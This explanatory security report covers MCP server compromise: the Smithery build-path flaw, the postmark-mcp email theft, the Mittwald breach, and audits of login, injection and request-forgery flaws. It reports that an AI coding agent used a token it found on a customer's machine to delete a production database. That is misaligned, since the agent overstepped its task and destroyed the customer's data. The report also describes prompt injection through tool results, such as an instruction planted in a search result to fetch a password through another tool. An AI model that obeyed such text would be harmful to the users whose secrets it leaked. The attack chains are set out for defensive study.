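# Compromise of MCP server infrastructure, and how provenance, signing, secret rotation and intrusion detection limit it

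## What is an MCP server, and what does an attacker gain by controlling one?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting AI applications to external tools and data sources. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an AI application over this protocol. One server might search a company's files, while another might send email or query a database. The server usually holds the credentials its tools need, so an attacker who controls it can use those credentials and change what it sends to the AI application.

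MCP has been adopted quickly. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits, though that figure includes downloads by automated builds and so is not a count of users. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers on the public internet. Attackers can gain control of a server through the platform that hosts it, flaws in the running program, or the outside code and build systems used to make it. Four defences limit the damage to varying degrees: provenance (signed records of how a build platform produced the software), signatures on the packaged server, replacement of secrets, and monitoring for intruders.

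### A file search, step by step

Suppose a company connects its AI assistant to a server that searches the company's files, and an employee asks for last year's contract with a supplier. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation, the assistant application is the "host". The host runs one MCP client for each server, and that client maintains the connection and carries messages between the host and the server.

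The client first fetches the server's list of tools. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema for its inputs. The host merges the lists from all connected servers and makes them available to the model. When the model outputs a call to the search tool, with the supplier's name as an argument, the host routes that call to the file-search server. The server then sends its own request to the file service, with its stored key attached. The service checks the key and returns the matching documents, which the server wraps in a result. The host places the result in the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output.

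In this set-up, the file service receives a valid key and never deals with the employee. It returns whatever the key gives access to, which can be much more than the employee is allowed to read. The model receives the tool descriptions and search results as text, alongside the employee's question.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and that the host must enforce this. The file-search server should therefore receive little more than the search terms.

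### Where the server runs

Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) defines two standard ways for an AI application to connect to an MCP server. The application starts a local server as a child process on the same machine and exchanges messages with it through its standard input and output. A remote server runs elsewhere, receives messages over HTTP, and typically serves many clients at once.

An ordinary local server can do whatever the user's own programs can do, even though it looks safer because nothing outside the machine needs to reach it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises client makers to warn users that local servers run with the client's privileges, and to run these servers in a sandbox that restricts access to files and the network.

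What an attacker gains from a remote server depends largely on who operates it. The company in the example could run the file-search server itself. The file service could also run one for all its customers, as the error-tracking company Sentry does for its own product. GitGuardian, a security company that looks for leaked secrets, describes a third arrangement, in which a registry such as Smithery hosts servers that other people wrote and that users would otherwise run themselves. This saves everyone work but puts thousands of unrelated servers, and the credentials that pass through them, under one operator.

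### From source code to a running server

The file-search server has a history before it answers its first request, and different people control each part of it.

| Step | What happens there | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Source repository | Developers keep the code and the list of outside packages it needs | The developers, and anyone who gets into their accounts |
| Build platform | A service such as GitHub Actions turns source code into a package or image | The platform's operator; the developers write the build instructions |
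| Package or container registry | npm, PyPI or Docker Hub stores and distributes the finished files | The registry's operator; whoever holds the right to publish |
| Machine that runs the server | The program runs and handles credentials | The user, the company's administrators or a hosting provider |
| AI application and its MCP client | The client connects, and the host passes results to the model | The application's maker, and the user who configures it |

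The Model Context Protocol project also runs a directory, the MCP Registry, which holds only metadata pointing to packages stored elsewhere. For an npm package, the registry checks that the package carries the same server name as the directory entry. For a remote server, it checks that the publisher controls the server's name but, according to the project's documentation, not its address.

Users of a hosted server receive only a web address, not the files they could inspect if they installed the server locally, so they rely on the provider for any check on the package. In the Smithery arrangement that GitGuardian examined, the provider also built the image from the developer's repository, so one company was responsible for two rows of the table.

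A container image is a packaged file system and start command from which a machine can run a server in isolation. Its digest is a cryptographic hash that identifies that exact image, because any change to the content changes the digest. A digital signature is a value that someone computes from a file or digest with a private key and that others can check with the matching public key. It ties the content to the holder of the private key but is no evidence that the content is harmless.

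An API key is a fixed string that a service accepts as proof that a program may use an account, often until somebody revokes it. A session token is a string that a website issues after login so that the user need not log in again for each request; until it expires, it generally works for anyone who presents it. (MCP once had sessions of its own, but the July 2026 version removed them. "Session token" here has its ordinary web meaning.)

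### What control of the server yields

The most obvious thing an attacker gains is the stored key. The server needs the key in usable form whenever it calls the file service, so encrypting it on disk does little against someone who can already run code inside the server. The attacker can copy the key and use it from another machine, even after the server is cleaned up, until someone revokes it.

Some servers store no API key, and each client sends its own with its requests. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* rates this as theoretically the safest method if developers implement it correctly. It leaves less for an intruder to find on disk, but the keys still pass through the server. GitGuardian's researchers recorded the traffic arriving at a server on Smithery and found a client's API key in a request. An intruder who keeps recording this traffic can collect a key from each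 customer who connects, and the customers have no obvious way to notice.

The attacker may not need to steal a key. Code inside the server can use the existing connection to download every contract, delete a folder, or share a document with an outside account. The file service would log a familiar server presenting a valid key. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that requests made with a stolen token also appear legitimate to the service that receives them. At this point, the scope of the credential limits the harm. A key that can only read one folder allows much less harm than an administrator's key.

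An attacker who controls the file-search server can also manipulate the model by adding instructions to a search result, such as to look up a password with another tool and include it in the next search. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It weakens the separation between servers described above, because the file-search server cannot reach the email server but the model can call both. According to GitGuardian, the possible consequences range from disclosure of sensitive information to running commands on the user's machine. This gain is less certain than a stolen key, because an injection's success depends on the model, the other tools available and whether the application asks the user before acting. The attacker can also return false data without any instructions, such as a contract with a different bank account number.

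Last, the attacker gains a foothold wherever the server runs. A local server runs on the user's own computer, alongside other files and saved logins. A self-hosted one may run on the company's internal network, and a hosted one runs on the provider's infrastructure. A hostile server can sometimes also reach systems on the client's internal network without running any code on the client's side. During login, the server supplies web addresses that the client then fetches, and *Security Best Practices* describes how those addresses can point at internal machines or at a cloud provider's metadata service, which often exposes credentials to programs running in that cloud.

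### Honest servers and malicious ones

All of this applies both to an honest server that someone has broken into and to a server whose author meant to steal, but the difference matters for defence. The developer of a compromised honest server is also a victim and can publish a fix, and investigators have a clean version to compare against. A malicious author controls the source repository from the start, and that author's signature would be genuine.

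The best-known malicious case is postmark-mcp, an npm package that let AI assistants send email through the mail service Postmark. Koi, the security company that reported it, found that the author had copied code from Postmark's legitimate repository and published it on npm under the same name. Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy (BCC) of every outgoing email to an address the author controlled. Postmark said that it was not involved, that it had not published its MCP server on npm before the incident, and that its own service remained secure.

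Koi called this the first real-world sighting of a malicious MCP server. Its estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day is uncertain. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that a fifth of them were in active use, and guessed at 10 to 50 emails a day for each of the resulting 300 organisations. The Hacker News (2025) says the package was uploaded on 15 September 2025 and downloaded 1,643 times in total. The malicious version followed on 17 September, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*. If both dates are right, clean versions were available for about two days before the malicious one, which is hard to reconcile with Koi's description of a tool that developers had come to trust as part of their daily work.

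The theft is not in doubt, and it shows how little an attacker needs. The package's author didn't need anyone's Postmark key, because the users' own servers sent the copies with the users' credentials. The model received no sign of trouble either, because the email it called the tool to send went out. After Koi contacted the author, the author deleted the package from npm, but this didn't affect copies already installed.

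### Static keys and what OAuth was meant to change

The damage from a compromise depends heavily on the kind of credential the server holds. Many servers hold static API keys or personal access tokens, which stay valid for months or years. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a study of more than 5,200 open-source servers for the security company Astrix, found that 53% relied on static secrets and 8.5% used OAuth. It also reports that 88% of servers need credentials, but that figure is based on a language model's assessment, and the study's text, as reproduced by NHIMG, acknowledges that it is probably inaccurate.

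Much of this is due to convenience, since a developer can paste an API key into a settings file in a minute. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* adds that some services people want to connect do not support OAuth, the standard for issuing short-lived, limited credentials, so many MCP tools ask users for API keys instead.

The same article, by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, describes how keys are stored. The official servers for GitLab, Postgres and Google Maps took their credentials from command-line arguments or environment variables, which the AI application often fills from a configuration file. On macOS, Claude Desktop kept that file in plain text, and any user or process on the machine could read it. Cursor and Windsurf, two AI code editors, stored conversation logs with equally loose permissions, which exposed any key that a user typed into the chat. A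 community-written server for the design tool Figma saved its token in a file that other users could also overwrite under some system settings. An attacker could then swap in a token for their own account and wait for the victim to save confidential designs there. All of these attacks work by reading or changing a file, without breaking into the MCP server. Trail of Bits recommends keeping credentials in the operating system's encrypted credential store instead.

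OAuth is a standard that lets a user log in at a service and approve limited access for a program, which then receives a token instead of the user's password. MCP adopted it in March 2025 in the hope that servers would use short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens, so that a stolen token would give access to less and expire sooner. Adoption is partial, and the specification allows this. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional and says local servers should take their credentials from the environment, the arrangement in which Trail of Bits found exposed keys.

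The OAuth figures are also easy to misread because the file search involves two separate logins, one from the client to the MCP server and one from the MCP server to the file service. MCP's authorization rules mostly govern the first. The server must accept only tokens issued for it and must not pass them on, so it needs a separate credential to call the file service. A server can therefore handle client logins correctly with OAuth while still using a five-year-old API key to call the file service.

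Of the 7,973 remote servers that Zhou and colleagues studied, 30.45% used OAuth to authenticate callers, 29% used static tokens or keys, and 40.55% let anyone call their tools without logging in. Most of the open servers they sampled seemed to be tests or demonstrations. *Exposed by Design* (2026), an audit of 414 internet-facing servers, found no OAuth on 380 of them (about 92%, compared with about 70% in Zhou's study), so the result evidently depends on which servers are sampled. Neither figure shows which credentials the servers held for the services behind them.

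OAuth gives only limited protection, even between the server and the services behind it. GitGuardian points to the 2025 attack on the sales software company Salesloft, in which intruders exploited the way the company stored OAuth secrets for its customers' accounts. A server that stores tokens for many customers is still a valuable target, and an intruder who stays inside it can collect each new token as it arrives.

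## How did one flaw expose thousands of hosted MCP servers?

In June 2025 researchers at GitGuardian gained control of the cloud account in which the registry Smithery ran more than 3,000 apps, most of them MCP servers written by other people. They submitted their own server for hosting and used one setting in its build configuration to reach a file containing a login for Smithery's cloud provider. They did not attack any of the other servers.

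The flaw at Smithery exposed hosted servers even if their developers and users had made no mistakes, whereas the rogue postmark-mcp package could harm only people who installed it.

### From a build setting to a stored login

A contributor who wanted Smithery to host a server put the code in a GitHub repository, along with a configuration file for the build. Smithery copied the repository to a builder machine and turned it into a container image with Docker, a common program for building and running such images. Docker follows a Dockerfile, a list of build instructions that the contributor also writes. Those instructions can run almost any program, because servers need to install packages and compile code. Smithery therefore ran strangers' code on its builder by design, and Smithery's safety depended on what that code could access.

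Docker lets the instructions copy files only from one folder, the "build context", which the builder supplies when the build starts. At Smithery, the contributor's configuration named that folder. It should have been the repository or a folder inside it, but Smithery didn't check, so the setting accepted any location on the builder, including the folder above the repository. This kind of flaw is called path traversal, where an input that should name a place inside one folder leads out of it.

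The researchers could not request the whole disk because the build account had to be able to read every file in the chosen folder, and special system files could make the copy fail. The folder also had to contain the researchers' own Dockerfile at a predictable location. The folder directly above the repository met both conditions. It turned out to be the build account's home directory, where Linux programs usually keep their settings and saved logins.

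The attack then took two builds. The first sent the researchers a list of the files in the home directory, including the settings file where Docker can save its registry logins. The second sent them that file, which contained a token for the container registry of Fly.io, the cloud company whose machines Smithery used to run the servers. The token was presumably there so the builder could upload finished images.

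### From one login to 3,243 apps

A container registry token should only let its holder store and fetch images, but this one also worked on Fly.io's Machines API, which programs use to start, stop and control machines. GitGuardian explains that Fly.io uses one type of token for both services, and only a token's privileges determine which services it can access. Registry access alone could have been serious, since an attacker who can replace a stored image may get altered code into the next deployment.

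Smithery's token had privileges over a whole "organization", Fly.io's name for an account that groups apps together. The researchers requested a list of apps through the API and got 3,243. Most corresponded to a hosted MCP server and the rest ran parts of Smithery's own service, so the figure is only a rough count of MCP servers and an even rougher one of customers.

The API could also run commands inside the machines. The researchers sent a harmless command to check which account it would run under. It ran as root, the Linux administrator account, which can read and change practically everything in the machine.

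The researchers used this access to capture the client's API key mentioned earlier. They recorded traffic on one hosted server and found a key for Brave's search service in the parameters of an incoming request. Encryption between client and server would not have protected the key, because the server has to decrypt the request to use it, and anyone with root access can read whatever the server can.

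GitGuardian concluded that an attacker could have taken the secrets of thousands of clients for hundreds of services. The token did give access to the whole organization, but the number of potential victims is more of a guess. A recorder captures keys only from clients that connect while it is running. The researchers published one captured key from one server and didn't report how many of the other servers were in regular use.

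### The repair

The researchers noticed the path traversal on 10 June 2025. By 13 June they had the whole attack working and reported it to Smithery, which acknowledged the report the same day. Smithery deployed a partial fix and replaced the exposed token on 14 June, and completed the fix the next day. GitGuardian published its account on 15 October.

Replacing the token mattered as much as fixing the setting: in *Access tokens*, Fly.io gives the default lifetime of its tokens as 20 years.

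GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw maliciously, and French (2025), in *Smithery.ai fixes path traversal flaw that exposed 3,000 MCP servers*, also reports none. This is reassuring but doesn't prove that nobody did, because the published timeline starts with the discovery and doesn't show how long the flaw had existed, and neither account describes a search of Smithery's or Fly.io's logs. If an earlier intruder had recorded customers' keys, Smithery's new token would not have made those keys safe. Only the customers could have revoked them, through Brave or whichever other service had issued them.

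### What would have broken the chain

The most direct control is path confinement. Before starting a build, the platform works out the real location of the folder the contributor named and refuses anything outside the repository. This check is easy to get slightly wrong, because a path that looks harmless as text may still lead outside through a symbolic link in the repository, which is a file that points to another location.

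BuildKit, a toolkit for building images, had a flaw of this type until version 0.28.1. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-33748 Detail*, published in March 2026, when a build took its source from a Git address naming a subfolder, weak checks on that subfolder could give the build access to files outside the repository, though only on the same mounted file system. GitHub scored the severity at 8.2 out of 10. Since even a tool as widely used as BuildKit had this kind of flaw, a company that builds strangers' code should assume that its own check will fail at some point.

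Single-use builders are another common recommendation, and the isolation rules in SLSA, the specification for grading build provenance, have a similar purpose. The platform creates a fresh machine for each build and destroys it afterwards, so that one contributor cannot read what another left behind or plant something for the next build. This probably would not have stopped the researchers, because the Fly.io token was on the machine during their own build, and a fresh machine with that token would have leaked it too. Smithery may already have been using fresh machines, since the file list that GitGuardian published shows a single repository and a single log from Fly.io's command-line tool, dated the evening of the discovery.

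Keeping credentials out of reach of the build would have worked much better. A builder with no credentials can produce the image, and a separate machine that never runs contributors' instructions can upload it. The path traversal would then have exposed a home directory with little worth stealing. Blocking the builder's outgoing connections is a weaker defense, because many builds have to download packages, and any file that a build copies into the image is still there when the finished server goes online.

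Even if the token had still leaked, one that worked only on the registry would have kept the researchers out of the running machines, but Fly.io may not offer one. Fly.io's *Access tokens* lists several types, including tokens for a whole organization, read-only tokens, tokens for a single app, and tokens that can only run commands in one app's machines, but none for the registry alone. The single-app token, which Fly.io recommends for sharing with outside build services, is probably the closest fit. Smithery could have issued a new one for each build, valid for an hour or so. Anyone who stole it would mainly have gained control of the app running their own server.

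This would not have been a complete separation, because single-app tokens can also manage encrypted tunnels into the organization's private network. Fly.io acknowledges that it used to suggest one all-powerful token for everything, advice it has since withdrawn. It is unknown whether Smithery followed that advice, but the advice helps explain how such tokens end up on build machines.

The last control is separating tenants, the customers who share a platform. In *One App Per Customer*, Fly.io recommends a separate app for each customer, so that an intruder in one app cannot see the secrets stored for another. Smithery seems to have done roughly this, with one app per hosted server. This separation is a good defence when an intruder breaks into one server, but it does not stop someone with a token that can run commands in all of them.

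Apps on an organization's default network can contact each other privately, and Fly.io suggests in *Custom private networks* that each customer who runs untrusted code get a separate network. The published excerpt of Smithery's app list shows only two of 3,243 entries, a hosted server and what looks like one of Smithery's internal apps, and both were on the default network. Two entries are weak evidence, but if they were typical, a malicious server could have tried to contact other apps on the network without stealing a token.

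Splitting the servers across separate Fly.io organizations would have limited the researchers, because an organization's token doesn't work outside it. Running 3,000 organizations would be a lot of work, but even a handful would have helped. Smithery could have kept its own services in one and spread the contributors' servers over several others. Separate networks would not have stopped the researchers, because they sent their commands through Fly.io's API, not from one machine to another.

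### The same kind of token at Railway

The problem of overly powerful tokens extends beyond Smithery and Fly.io. In April 2026, a token from Railway, another cloud hosting company, led to the loss of a customer's production database without any attacker being involved. The customer's AI coding agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found a long-lived Railway token on the customer's machine and used it to delete the database. Writing on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offered tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but Abdelwahab says the set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious and the easiest route produced a token with more access than the job required.

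OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) evidently describes the same incident. It names the customer as PocketOS, a rental-management platform, and puts the outage at 30 hours. Its AI-generated summary mentions significant data loss, but according to Abdelwahab, Railway recovered the database and all of the customer's data.

Railway responded by delaying deletions through its API for 48 hours so that customers can undo them. This sensibly limits what an over-privileged token can destroy. It would not have helped at Smithery, because the main danger there was that someone would irreversibly copy keys.

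### Is central hosting worth the risk?

As the app list shows, one unchecked setting put every tenant within reach, which is a clear argument against central hosting. GitGuardian concludes that a concentration of servers attracts attackers. But central hosting also let Smithery close the hole for every tenant within two days of the report, without any server author having to install an update or even know about the problem.

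Self-hosted software gets repaired far more slowly. One example is n8n, an open-source program that companies use to connect apps and automate tasks between them. It holds keys to many services, which puts it in a similar position to an MCP server, though it isn't one as such. An n8n flaw that let outsiders take over the machine without logging in was disclosed on 7 January 2026, according to Censys, a company that scans the internet. Version 1.121.0 was already free of the flaw, but TechRadar's *Thousands of n8n instances under threat from top security issue* reported that nearly 60,000 installations were still vulnerable, a figure that doesn't show how many were broken into.

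Self-hosted MCP servers have the same difficulty. The audit in *Exposed by Design* led to 68 vulnerability advisories, of which 19 were public at the time of writing and 49 were still under embargo. Flaws under embargo may already be fixed, but each case needs its own report and repair, and everyone who runs the affected software has to update it. Some flaws go away without a repair because the server goes offline. Of the 464 servers that the audit confirmed on 21 July 2026, 193 were unreachable three days later.

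An incident at Asana, which makes project-management software, shows both the risk and the benefit of central hosting. Asana ran a single MCP server for all the customers who used the service. UpGuard (2025) reports that a bug, apparently present since the launch on 1 May 2025, could show one company's data to MCP users at another. Asana discovered the bug on 4 June and took the server offline. Every company that used the server had been at risk for about five weeks, and the shutdown ended that risk for all of them at once. There was no indication that anyone had exploited the bug. Asana could also give customers logs so they could check for themselves, which would have been hard if each had run a separate copy. However, the shutdown interrupted service for every customer, from 5 to 17 June according to SANS's *NewsBites* (2025), and users then had to reconnect by hand because Asana had reset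 every connection.

A central host can also inspect everything it hosts. Invariant Labs' *Announcing our partnership with Smithery* (2025) describes an automated scanner that, from April 2025, checked all servers on Smithery for vulnerabilities and showed the results on their registry pages. Few people who install a server themselves would run such checks. But the scanner examined the contributors' servers, and the flaw the researchers found less than two months later was in Smithery's own build process.

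Customers of a host also depend on its business decisions. On 14 January 2026, Smithery (2026) announced that it was ending its free hosting plan and gave customers on that plan until 1 March. It blamed "architectural constraints" and said it was rebuilding the platform from scratch. The announcement does not mention the June flaw, so there is no good reason to think the rebuild was a response to it.

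A competent central host is probably safer for a small team that would otherwise leave a server unpatched for months. A company whose own security staff can patch within days has less to gain, and it takes on risk from the host's other customers. Much also depends on how the host is built. The Smithery flaw reached so many servers because an organization-wide token was kept on a machine that ran strangers' code. A host can avoid this and still be able to repair every server at once.

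## How are running MCP servers broken into?

In October 2026 an attacker broke into the MCP server of Mittwald, a German web hosting company. Customers used the server to let an AI assistant manage their sites through mStudio, Mittwald's control panel. The attacker exploited a flaw in the running server, whereas the researchers who broke into Smithery had come in through its build process. The attacker read the session tokens of customers who had connected an assistant and compromised 56 customer projects.

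### The Mittwald breach

Most of the public information comes from a report that Mittwald's managing director, Robert Meyer, published on 7 November and from the company's page of answers to customers' questions. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) summarises both. The attacker first tested the flaw on the evening of 21 October, when much of the industry was busy with PHP2Shell, an unrelated flaw in PHP. From 23 October the attacker used the platform much as a normal customer would, but also registered test accounts and tried simple injection attacks, in which a program mistakes part of its input for a command. On 27 October the attacker registered another account and exploited the flaw five minutes later.

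Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour in one of its systems on 4 November, eight days after the break-in. It locked the attacker's first account, identified the MCP server as the way in and switched it off. The next day it blocked the projects that showed traces of the attacker, paused new sign-ups, and closed mStudio and SSH (remote command-line access) to customers. By 6 November it had examined the 56 projects, and repeated scans found no others. It restored logins on 7 November.

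Each stolen token gave the attacker the customer's own rights in mStudio, including access to every project the customer could reach. The attacker read no passwords but didn't need them, since a session token works without the password or a second factor. The attacker could have reached the 56 projects with a small number of tokens, because an agency may manage many clients' sites from one account. Cyberdine Systems' *Mittwald gehackt*, written by another hosting company, adds that some projects showed signs that someone had retrieved files, databases or mailboxes.

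Mittwald revoked all the tokens and blocked API keys as a precaution. This made the stolen tokens useless, but the attacker could already have used one to add an SSH user or copy a database password. The company told anyone who had used the MCP server after 27 October to assume a compromise (Cornelißen, 2026, *Mittwald*). Those customers had to delete unknown keys and SSH users, and replace any credentials for outside services stored in their projects.

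The attackers came back during the night before 12 November, this time through a flaw in Mittwald's company website. Mittwald took the site offline and closed mStudio, the customer centre and SSH again. It found no sign that anyone had reached its internal systems, and customers' websites and mailboxes kept running. By the afternoon of 13 November everything was back except the MCP server, which Mittwald is keeping offline until further notice.

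The cause is still unknown. Martin (2026) reported in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* that it was unclear whether the flaw was in Mittwald's own code or in the open-source MCP libraries. A flaw in the libraries could also affect other companies' servers. Meyer promised a detailed account for the following week, but it had not appeared by 13 November, and no postmortem seems to have been published by early December.

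Meyer also believes that the attacker used AI tools, because the logs show some steps only seconds apart that would have taken a human much longer. An AI agent is quite plausible in late 2026, but an ordinary script could explain the speed equally well. When Martin asked Mittwald how it had told the two apart, the company did not immediately respond, and it offered no other evidence. Logs could be stronger evidence if they showed the attacker meeting unexpected errors and finding ways around them within seconds, which a fixed script can't do.

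### Missing and broken logins

The attacker who broke into Mittwald registered an account shortly beforehand, which suggests but doesn't prove that the flaw worked only for logged-in users. Many MCP servers don't require callers to log in. Anyone who finds such a server's address can list its tools and call them, and the server carries out each call with its own stored credentials.

Zhou and colleagues found an open server that was meant for internal use but had no authentication. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 customer records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The researchers reported the flaw, which is now publicly listed as CVE-2025-61510.

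This mistake is easy to make because MCP began mainly as a way to run servers on the user's own machine, where strangers cannot call them. *Exposed by Design* points out that popular cloud platforms give each new program a public address and leave authentication to the developer. The same audit counted 687 tools on 640 servers that offered shell commands, which control the operating system, without requiring a credential. An attacker can abuse such a tool without finding a programming error, because it is designed to run commands. But the audit identified these tools largely from their names and descriptions, and some may run in sandboxes where a command can do little harm.

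A server's login can also fail to keep people out. In the cases the audit reported to developers, fixed tokens were often predictable or empty. In an authentication bypass, the server checks credentials, but some requests get around the check. A developer may protect most of a server's addresses but forget one, or the code may accept a malformed credential.

CVE-2026-59822 is an authentication bypass in LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that companies use to reach many AI models and tools. A bypass in such a gateway is potentially serious because the gateway can hold keys to all the services behind it. Surveys easily miss these flaws because a scanner that sends an ordinary request without credentials gets a refusal and records the server as protected.

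### Input that becomes a command

Command injection lets an attacker run commands with the server's rights. Suppose a tool converts images by passing the shell a command that contains the image's file name. The shell gives some characters a special meaning, so a carefully written file name can end the intended command and start another. The usual remedy is to start the conversion program directly and pass the file name as a separate argument, so that no shell interprets it.

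An MCP server's input usually comes from a model, which may have taken it from an email or a web page. An attacker who cannot connect to the server may therefore still be able to attack it through something the model reads. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) describes a related route, in which text in one server's tool descriptions leads the model to send harmful input to a different server. The four AI applications studied in the paper ask the user to confirm each tool call by default. This protects the server only if the user reads the input, and the applications also have an "auto-run" mode that skips the confirmation.

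Servers that paste input into a database query have the same weakness. The audit in *Exposed by Design* groups this with command injection and gives the example of lectorium-corpus-mcp, a server for searching a collection of documents. Its search tool put the caller's words straight into the query. The auditor sent input that made the search condition always true, and the server returned a much larger reply than normal. The maintainer has since released a patch.

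Another server in the audit, frootai, inserted tool input into the instructions for its own language model. The model's replies repeated the auditor's injected text word for word. This proves that the text reached the model, but not that the model would follow whatever instructions it contained, so the audit overstates the finding when it calls this full control over the model's instructions.

Input can also lead a server to the wrong file. An MCP server can send a long list in pages, with a marker that the client returns to get the next page. On several servers, the auditor could replace this marker with a file path that led out of the intended folder, much like the build setting at Smithery. A client can send back anything, but developers may be inclined to trust the marker because their own server issued it. Akamai, which runs a large content-delivery network, likewise attributes a group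 of MCP server flaws to insufficient checks at the back end.

### Requests forged through the server

Many tools fetch whatever web address the caller supplies. The request then comes from the server's machine, which can often reach places that an outsider cannot, such as an internal database or a cloud provider's metadata service. An attacker gives the tool an internal address, and the server returns what it finds there. This is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). If the metadata service returns cloud credentials, the attacker can then use them without going through the MCP server. Trend Micro's *Cloud ist das neue Schlachtfeld für MCP-Sicherheit* warns that an exposed server can, in the worst case, lead to the compromise of a company's entire cloud account.

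*Exposed by Design* describes a recent case, epwforge, a document-processing server with a tool that accepted any address. When the auditor gave the tool the address of Amazon's metadata service, the server took 11.9 seconds to answer, compared with 0.3 seconds in a control test. The auditor concluded that the server could reach the metadata service and, by implication, the credentials there.

The delay of nearly 12 seconds is decent evidence that the server tried to connect, but the attempt may have timed out, since a working metadata service normally answers almost at once. The auditor retrieved no content from the service, so the case demonstrates a forged request but not access to credentials.

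The fix limited the tool to a list of approved sites. The tool also has to check redirects against that list, or an approved site could redirect the server to an internal address.

### Tokens and replies that reach the wrong party

An access token normally specifies its audience, the service meant to accept it. Some servers check only that a trusted login provider signed the token and that it hasn't expired. Suppose employees use the same provider to log in to a lunch-ordering site and to the company's file search. Whoever controls the lunch site receives tokens from every employee who orders lunch. If the file-search server doesn't check the audience, the lunch site's operator can use those tokens to read the employees' files.

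The MCP specification has required servers to check an access token's audience since June 2025, according to Zhou and colleagues. Their tests covered nine kinds of login flaw but not this one, so their figures don't show how many servers skip the check.

Researchers have found that MCP servers often send the results of a login to the wrong address. A server can't know every client in advance, so many let clients register themselves and specify the address the user's browser should return to after login. If the server accepts any address from anyone, an attacker can register a client with their own address and send the victim a login link. The victim sees a genuine login page and approves the request. The server then sends the attacker a one-time code, which the attacker exchanges for a token.

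MCP clients normally protect this authorization code with PKCE, a method that uses a temporary secret to stop an eavesdropper from using the code. PKCE doesn't help here because the attacker started the login and chose the secret. The attack requires the victim to follow a link and approve the request, and it gives the attacker that user's access, not control of the server.

An MCP server can send a reply to the wrong client even without an attacker. In October 2026, security advisories described this flaw in the MCP TypeScript SDK, the project's library for TypeScript servers and clients. It can happen when a developer has two clients share one server object. MCP matches each reply to its request by a number that the client chooses, so two clients can easily use the same number. The second request can then overwrite the record of where the first reply should go, and the second client receives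 the first client's data.

A developer can avoid this by creating a separate server object for each connection. The mistake is hard to notice in testing, because a single tester never has two clients waiting at once. Asana's 2025 bug similarly showed one company's data to another's users. A mix-up of this kind could in principle explain how one Mittwald customer's account gave access to other customers' tokens, but so could an injection flaw, and there is no evidence for either.

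### How common are these flaws?

The number of exposed servers has grown quickly. Trend Micro's *Über das Netzwerk exponierte MCP-Server sind Backdoors* counted 492 servers without client authentication or encryption, and the company later reported that the number of exposed servers had almost tripled within months. *Exposed by Design* reports that by May 2026 the scanning company Censys could see more than 21,000 MCP addresses on the public internet, but that figure includes servers that require a login.

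Three studies give more detail, although they looked at different groups of servers in different ways.

| Study | How it chose servers | Number examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, survey | Two search engines for internet-connected machines, then a test connection | 7,973 live servers | 40.55% let anyone call their tools |
| Zhou and colleagues, login tests | Servers from the survey that allowed self-registration and a complete test login | 119 servers | All had at least one login flaw; 96.6% had a flaw in client registration |
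| *Exposed by Design*, scan of 21 July 2026 | Eleven sources, including registries and search engines, then a test connection | 464 live servers | 106 (23%) let anyone call their tools |
| *Exposed by Design*, active tests | Servers from four scans in July 2026 that answered the test messages | 414 servers | Command injection flagged on 38 (9%), SSRF on 29 (7%) |
| Li and Gao | Entries in six public registries; automated analysis of code from four of them | 67,057 entries collected | 833 servers with exploitable flaws |

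The survey by Zhou and colleagues gives the best available estimate of how many MCP servers are open. They started with 28,715 possible addresses and kept only those that responded correctly to an MCP greeting. Two researchers checked 100 of the remaining servers by hand and found that one wasn't an MCP server. The search engines may still not list a representative selection of servers. Since the sampled open servers were mostly tests or demonstrations, the share of servers that put real data at risk is probably much smaller than 40%.

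The second study found open access on a smaller share of servers, 23%, possibly because it also drew on registries. Its discussion gives 92% as the rate of "unauthenticated servers", but many of those servers use a credential other than OAuth.

The login tests confirmed 325 flaws on 119 servers, a small part of the 2,428 that used OAuth. Only 1,118 of the OAuth servers advertised self-registration, and the researchers then removed duplicates and servers they couldn't test, including 316 with strict company access controls. This left out many servers whose owners were probably the most careful. The researchers also did not carry out complete attacks on real users' data. The tests are good evidence that flawed client registration is common on servers that anyone can sign up to, but weaker evidence about the rest.

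The rates for injection and forged requests are the least certain. They come from one researcher's automated tests, which may wrongly flag a server that replies slowly or unusually. The researcher describes the counts as estimates, but confirmed the 68 reported vulnerabilities by hand. The sample also leaves out servers that refused the test messages, so the rates apply only to servers that respond to unknown clients. But outside tests can also miss flaws that occur only with unusual input, and no count of this kind includes local servers.

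Li and Gao analysed code without contacting running servers, so their method can find flaws that an outside test would miss. But an attacker may be unable to reach a flaw in the code, for example because the operator put a login in front of it. Dividing their 833 vulnerable servers by the 67,057 entries would not give the share that are vulnerable, because they did not analyse the code behind every entry.

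Only 9 (22%) of the 41 servers that the audit rated critical on 21 July were gone three days later, compared with 41.6% of all servers. With so few critical servers, the difference could be chance, but the audit suggests that the most dangerous servers last longer because people rely on them for real work.

### Is running any configured command a design flaw?

Local servers don't appear in these scans. In April 2026, OX Security reported that MCP's local transport runs whatever command it is configured with. Its researchers call this a design flaw, while Anthropic says it is expected behaviour that needs the user's permission.

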